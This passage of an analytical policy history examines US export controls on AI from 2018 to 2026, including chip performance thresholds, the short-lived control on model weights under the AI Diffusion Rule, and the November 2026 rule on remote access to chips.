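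The plan would have required officials to write policies precise enough for a program to apply, manufacturers to add tamper-resistant parts, and customers to accept permanent checks on their work. Microsoft's summary gives no costs or test results. Screening customers was realistic, since Microsoft already restricted who could use its synthetic voice service because people could make deepfakes with it. Recognising a forbidden use is much harder, because an identity check can confirm that the customer is a police force but not whether the force is looking for a child or a dissident.

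### General-purpose and application-specific software

Flynn (2020), in *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence*, written for CSET, instead distinguished general-purpose software from application-specific software. Flynn opposed new controls on general-purpose software, such as the free libraries that developers use to build many kinds of AI systems. Companies give these libraries away because they benefit from wide use, so they have no reason to prevent copying. Application-specific software is built for a particular use. Its makers sell it and already protect it from piracy, so controls would be easier to enforce.

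Flynn thought that existing rules, such as the entries on police equipment, already covered the application-specific software that mattered. That is doubtful, because only a month earlier BIS had found a satellite-imagery tool it wanted to control that no entry described. The division also left out trained models with many uses. Flynn assumed that each trained system could do only one narrow task, but in the same year OpenAI introduced GPT-3, a language model that could do many.

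On hardware, Flynn largely repeated Matheny's 2019 comment, including the market shares and the Chinese supercomputer, and thanked Matheny for his help. The paper therefore adds little independent support for controlling chip-making machines before chips.

### Complaints about the pace

Members of both parties thought BIS was too slow. In December 2019 the Senate's Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, urged Commerce to hurry, and Republican senator Tom Cotton accused the department of a "troubling" lack of urgency. Rafaelof (2021) wrote *Unfinished Business* for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. The report criticised the delay in listing the technologies and the unclear method, and concluded that Commerce had "failed to carry out its responsibilities", as quoted in Reuters' *US agency not doing its job to halt tech to China's military*.

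By its own count, BIS had imposed 37 controls under Section 1758 by then. But 24 of them were on precursor chemicals, and only the satellite-imagery rule was about AI. None covered speech recognition, so the Chinese engineer in the earlier example still would not have needed a licence.

Jeremy Pelter, then acting head of BIS, answered the commission in September 2021. According to Export Compliance Daily (2021), he was willing to look for ways to speed up the work but would not give up on multilateral agreement just to publish controls sooner. Waiting for agreement could be slow. A rule on the advanced transistor design was already with other agencies in December 2019, but BIS did not publish its control on design software for chips that use it until August 2022, after the Wassenaar states had agreed.

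In May 2022 BIS stopped labelling technologies as emerging or foundational and instead called them all "Section 1758 technologies". The law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg explained that Congress had attached the same consequences to both terms, and that BIS had found that choosing between them sometimes delayed a control. The change ended a legally pointless argument over which label to use, but it did not speed up agreement with other countries. BIS immediately used the new label for a proposed unilateral control on four marine toxins, which it adopted as a multilateral control in January 2023.

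### Explanations for the narrow result

BIS imposed no broad controls after most commenters warned against them, but it had already written in the notice that it was looking for specific technologies within the categories, so it did not need the comments to change its mind. The comments may have strengthened its preference for multilateral controls, although it imposed the AI rule alone and asked for comments on it only afterwards.

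According to Cremean, agencies declined to impose substantial controls on AI software because many would have been ineffective, and effectiveness is one of the three factors in the statutory test. Pillsbury reports that officials said in July 2019 that they were assessing whether foreign companies had the same technologies. This shows that they were applying part of the test, but not that AI software failed it.

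Disagreement inside the government explains the delay better than it explains the narrowness of the rule. In Communications Daily's *Commerce Delays on Tech Controls Frustrate Industry* (2019), a Republican House staffer described tension between Commerce and the State Department over how far controls should go, and Padilla of IBM believed there was "a lot of interagency disagreement". Swanson and McCabe (2020), in *Trump effort to keep U.S. tech out of China alarms American firms*, reported that Commerce and the Pentagon were each divided internally. In Export Compliance Daily's *Former Biden, Trump Officials Say More Actions Expected to Constrain China Tech* (2024), Nazak Nikakhtar, acting head of BIS until August 2019, said career officials had found it hard to switch from promoting exports to restricting them. She had reason to blame her staff, since critics were blaming the bureau she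 had led. But the accounts come from people with different interests, and together they make serious disagreement likely.

The evidence on staffing is more concrete. Hirschhorn told the Senate Banking Committee that BIS was "one deep", meaning that if the engineer who reviewed machine tools broke his leg, a chemist could not take over. He put its budget at about $114 million and thought it needed at least $130 million. He had also heard that the government shutdown had delayed the work substantially, but the shutdown ended in January 2019 and can account for only a small part of a year's delay. Thin staffing would have made it hard to write many narrow rules, because each needs someone who knows the technology, but it would not have prevented a broad rule, which takes less expertise.

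The difficulty of defining AI best explains why no broad rule appeared. Hirschhorn predicted the problem before BIS published anything on AI, and the satellite-imagery rule confirmed his prediction. BIS defined the controlled software precisely, but a developer could avoid the control by changing one feature. Wider wording would have covered ordinary mapping software too. BIS turned to chips in October 2022, which are easier to define because officials can measure their speed.

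## Controls on chips, model weights and remote computing, 2022 to 2026

BIS later acted on two of the eleven AI entries in the 2018 notice, chips and cloud computing. It controlled exports of AI chips in October 2022, and in November 2026 it restricted the supply of chips to foreign data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies. Between those dates, it also tried to control model weights (the numbers a model learns in training), which were not listed in the notice.

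### Chips that officials could measure

The October 2022 rule required a licence to send China certain advanced chips, computers containing them and chipmaking machines. BIS explained in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) that it wanted to keep foreign military and intelligence services from using such chips to design weapons, speed up battlefield decisions and monitor citizens. In a 2019 comment, Matheny had recommended controls on the machines but not on the chips.

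An exporter could tell from a data sheet whether the rule covered a chip. The exporter multiplied the chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation, and compared the result with the limit of 4,800. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives 4,992. No comparable calculation exists for terms in the 2018 notice such as "speech recognition" or "planning".

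Companies could still design around the limit. The 2022 rule applied only if the chip also exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, so Nvidia sold China the A800, which was as fast as the A100 but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second. A developer could have avoided the satellite-imagery rule similarly, but BIS could fix the chip rule by changing the numbers. In October 2023 it removed the connection-speed criterion and added a measure of performance per square millimetre.

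The score does not depend on how a buyer uses the chip, so the rule also covered chips used for harmless work. BIS accepted a control on general-purpose goods because it could define them.

BIS issued the chip rule under its general powers in the Export Control Reform Act, which allow it to issue a rule without asking for comments first. It did not use Section 1758, and the rule is not on its list of controls under that section. BIS therefore did not have to apply the three statutory factors or propose the control to a multilateral body.

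A September 2024 rule came closer to what Congress had asked for in 2018. BIS added controls on quantum computers and their components, chip-making equipment, metal 3D printing equipment and know-how for an advanced transistor design. The rule did not add controls on AI methods. BIS had included two of the subjects, cooling equipment for quantum computers and the transistor, in its list of draft rules in December 2019. By 2024, BIS had stopped waiting for the whole Wassenaar Arrangement to agree, and it exempted exports to countries that had adopted equivalent controls.

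### The control on model weights

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It required a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world, with exceptions for companies from the United States and 18 allies. The existing strict rules still applied to China and other countries under arms embargoes. Most other countries received a quota for 2025 to 2027 equal to about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Larger buyers could exceed the quota if BIS approved their security.

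The rule also created ECCN 4E091 for the weights of advanced AI models. Developers often publish their models' designs, so the weights are the hardest part to reproduce. A thief can copy the weights instantly, and anyone who has them can more easily remove the safeguards against dangerous uses. BIS argued that a single leak could give a terrorist group permanent access to everything a model can do.

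BIS needed a measurable limit for models too, and chose the number of mathematical operations used in training. The entry covered models trained with 10<sup>26</sup> or more. BIS called this a "reasonable proxy" for a model's performance and said it would consider better measures. It did not set the limit lower because models trained with fewer operations were already available from foreign sources, so controlling them would have been ineffective.

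A company needed a licence to send controlled weights to any country, and BIS would by default refuse applications for most countries. Companies based in the United States or one of the 18 allies could use an exception if they met security conditions. The rule also applied to models trained abroad on controlled chips. It did not restrict customers who used a model over the internet without receiving its weights.

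The new rule also did not require companies based in the United States or an allied country to get a licence for their own foreign staff. The Internet Association and the chip association had asked for such an exemption in 2019. Under the rule, the Chinese speech engineer could have worked with the most advanced weights at her American company without a licence.

### How much training 10<sup>26</sup> operations is

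BIS included a method of counting in the entry's technical notes. In a simple network with *N* parameters (its weights), each piece of training data passes forward through the network, which takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2*N* operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes another 4*N*. For *D* pieces of data the total is

C = 6ND

Language models process text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. A model with one trillion parameters therefore reaches the threshold at about 16.7 trillion tokens:

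6 × 10<sup>12</sup> × 1.67 × 10<sup>13</sup> ≈ 10<sup>26</sup>

Llama 3.1, one of the largest open models at the time, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The training took about 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, or 38 per cent of the threshold.

The count of training operations included later training, such as fine-tuning. If more than a tenth of the training used unpublished data generated by one other model, the developer also had to add the operations that produced the data. If that model's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to add the operations used to train it. Without this provision, a company could have trained a small model on the answers of a large one and exported the small one freely.

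BIS exempted published weights, however powerful the model, because it judged that their benefits, for example to small research groups studying AI safety, outweighed the risks for the time being. It also exempted closed models trained with fewer operations than it would take to match the best published model, since someone who wanted a dangerous model would have no reason to steal one that was worse than a free one.

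Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* noted that a closed model built on an open one could still be covered if the developer added enough training. BIS's introduction put the limit on added training at 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, while the control entry put it at 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup>. Under both, the limit was instead a quarter of the training needed to match the best published model, if that was higher.

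The table applies the entry to five hypothetical models. The fourth row is the only one in which a published model is good enough to trigger the exemption for weaker closed models.

| Model | Covered by 4E091? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Closed, one trillion parameters, 17 trillion tokens | Yes | 1.02 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations |
| The same model with published weights | No | Published weights are exempt |
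| Closed, built on a published model with 10<sup>25</sup> further operations | No | Below the allowance for further training |
| The first model, after someone publishes a model that takes 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations to match | No | Weaker than the best published model |
| Closed, 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, 15 per cent of them on unpublished output from a closed model that took 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> | Yes | The two add up to 1.1 × 10<sup>26</sup> |

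The fourth row resembles the Internet Association's 2019 proposal to leave out technologies already available abroad. The published model could come from any country, so a Chinese laboratory could have freed American companies from the control by publishing a better model.

The threshold itself was a weaker idea, because developers keep finding better designs and a fixed number becomes a worse guide to performance every year. More training does generally improve a given design, as BIS said. But in December 2024, a few weeks before the rule, the Chinese company DeepSeek published its V3 model, which competed with leading American models. V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a thirtieth of the threshold.

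### Objections in 2019 and 2025

The main objections had changed little since 2019. The Semiconductor Industry Association said in January 2025 that the rule would cause US companies to lose markets to foreign competitors, and that officials had rushed it out without meaningful advice from industry. Nvidia complained that it would control technology already found in ordinary gaming computers. Commenters in 2019 had made a similar argument, pointing out that speech recognition and machine translation were used worldwide.

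The Diffusion Rule made the old comparison with the satellite controls much stronger, because it applied worldwide and set quotas for friendly countries such as Poland and India. The comparison was still imperfect because satellite buyers had good alternatives, while few companies outside the United States could supply comparable AI chips in quantity.

The complaint about consultation was also stronger. In 2018 BIS had asked questions before drafting any rules, but this time it published a finished rule and took comments afterwards, though it delayed compliance for four months.

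The industry was also less united. Anthropic, an AI developer, supported the Diffusion Rule in April 2025 and asked for parts of it to be stricter. Its interest in the outcome was as clear as Nvidia's, because it buys chips rather than selling them and chip controls hold back its foreign competitors.

### The end of the Diffusion Rule

In May 2025, just before companies had to start complying, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. According to Morrison Foerster, industry and allied governments had protested. The text stayed in the regulations, and companies were unsure whether the parts that restated earlier guidance still applied.

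Replacing the Diffusion Rule took a year and a half. In February 2026 the White House office that reviews regulations received a final rule from BIS called "AI Action Plan Implementation" (Chemical Facility Security News, *BIS Sends AI Action Plan Final Rule to OMB*, 2026). BIS had earlier said it planned to rescind only parts of the Diffusion Rule and replace them with something simpler.

BIS formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), and wrote that the rule "has never been enforced". The new rule deleted ECCN 4E091, as Morrison Foerster confirmed, but kept a few of the old rule's other provisions, including an exception for companies that manufacture chips abroad.

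The United States therefore no longer has a specific control on model weights. Unpublished weights are presumably EAR99 unless another entry describes them, so a company could ordinarily send them to China without a licence, though developers of the best closed models have strong commercial reasons not to.

### Renting a chip instead of buying it

A data centre in a third country could lawfully import advanced chips and let a Chinese company that could not buy them rent them to train a model. BIS had concluded in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not subject to the EAR, as the law firm Wiley explained in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

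The November 2026 rule makes this harder by controlling the chips rather than the rental service. Anyone who sends advanced chips to a data centre needs a licence if they know the centre will provide significant computing power to a company based in China or another arms-embargoed country, or to such a company's foreign subsidiary. "Significant" means a combined performance score of more than 12 million, which is equivalent to roughly 760 H100 chips at about 15,800 each.

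If a Norwegian data centre orders 5,000 H100s and plans to rent 1,000 of them to a Chinese AI company, the supplier needs a licence because those 1,000 chips have a combined score of 15.8 million. The supplier would not need one under this provision if the Chinese company rented only 500. Dividing the 1,000 chips between two sites does not remove the requirement if the sites are networked to work as one. If the data centre buys the chips for Norwegian customers and later decides to rent them to Chinese customers instead, the data centre must apply for the licence itself.

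BIS decides applications case by case. Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers. This exemption depends on what the customer does with the chips, which will be harder for a supplier to check than the number of chips.

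The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter files reports. In its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), BIS said the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. Comments are due by 19 January 2027, two months after the rule took effect.

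### Chinese chips and models under the controls

Matheny predicted in 2019 that controls on AI chips would encourage China to make its own. China has tried to do so, and Huawei sells a line of AI chips called Ascend. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said in May 2025 that his company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 to 50 per cent, and he called the controls a failure. But Nvidia's share would have fallen even if Chinese chips had not improved, because the US government had forbidden it to sell its best products there.

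Output is better evidence than market share. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, but warned that China was catching up quickly. Kessler had an interest in showing that the controls worked, and his estimate is now more than a year old. Some of Huawei's earlier supply was made outside China. In 2024 the research firm TechInsights found a processor made by TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, inside an Ascend chip. BIS has since made chip factories more responsible for finding out who their customers are, and it tightened those rules again in November 2026.

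Chinese models improved faster than Chinese chips. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800s. Nvidia designed the H800 to comply with the 2022 rule, and China could buy it until BIS changed the limits in 2023. V3 therefore shows that a Chinese laboratory could do excellent work with slightly restricted American hardware, but it is weak evidence about whether the laboratory could have done so with Chinese hardware. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money.

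The use of foreign data centres also suggests that Chinese chips had not fully replaced American ones. According to Wiley, the November 2026 rule followed concerns that foreign adversaries were running their work on chips in other countries, partly through rented cloud services. A company with enough good Chinese chips would have had little reason to rent American ones abroad. This evidence is indirect, however, and does not show how much computing power Chinese companies rented.

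Matheny was probably right about the incentive, but the controls had not produced a full replacement four years later. It is hard to say how much they accelerated Chinese production. Beijing had been subsidising a domestic chip industry since well before 2022, and while the controls on chips encouraged Chinese factories, the controls on chip-making machines slowed them. American policy also changed repeatedly. Washington stopped sales of Nvidia's H20, another chip made for China, in April 2025 and allowed them again that summer.

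### American companies and universities

Nvidia's research spending rose from $7.3 billion in the year to January 2023 to $12.9 billion two years later, while its annual revenue rose from $27 billion to $130.5 billion. Controls did not leave it short of money for research, which some had feared in 2019 would happen to American companies that lost sales. Nvidia did take a charge of $4.5 billion when Washington stopped the H20 sales, mostly for stock it could no longer sell.

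Nvidia's opponents can fairly say that the predicted harm did not happen. Nvidia can answer that it would have earned even more without the controls, and that its Chinese competitors will fund their research with the revenue they earn in its place. The figures are consistent with both arguments, because the worldwide boom in AI obscured any losses from the controls. Nvidia's exceptional success is also a poor guide to how smaller suppliers fared.

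Crosignani and colleagues (2024) studied a wider group of companies in *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling*, a staff report of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. When the US government restricted exports to particular Chinese customers, their American suppliers lost about $130 billion in combined market value, and the suppliers' profits, bank lending and employment fell. The suppliers also dropped unrestricted Chinese customers, and the researchers found no sign that they moved their business back to the United States or to friendly countries. These findings support the warnings of 2019 better than Nvidia's accounts do. However, the study measures the companies' losses but not the security benefit, and many of the restrictions it covers were unrelated to AI.

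These rules mostly did not cause the conflict over foreign students that universities had feared, because BIS never listed the AI methods that universities teach and study. The weights control would have affected few universities even if BIS had enforced it. A training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations costs about $140 million, assuming an H100 costs roughly $2 an hour and performs 400 trillion useful operations per second, and a university that published the resulting weights would have been exempt anyway. The conflict was probably limited because BIS avoided the broad controls universities had warned about, not because they had worried too much. They had objected to controls on proprietary AI know-how in joint projects with companies, which BIS did not impose.
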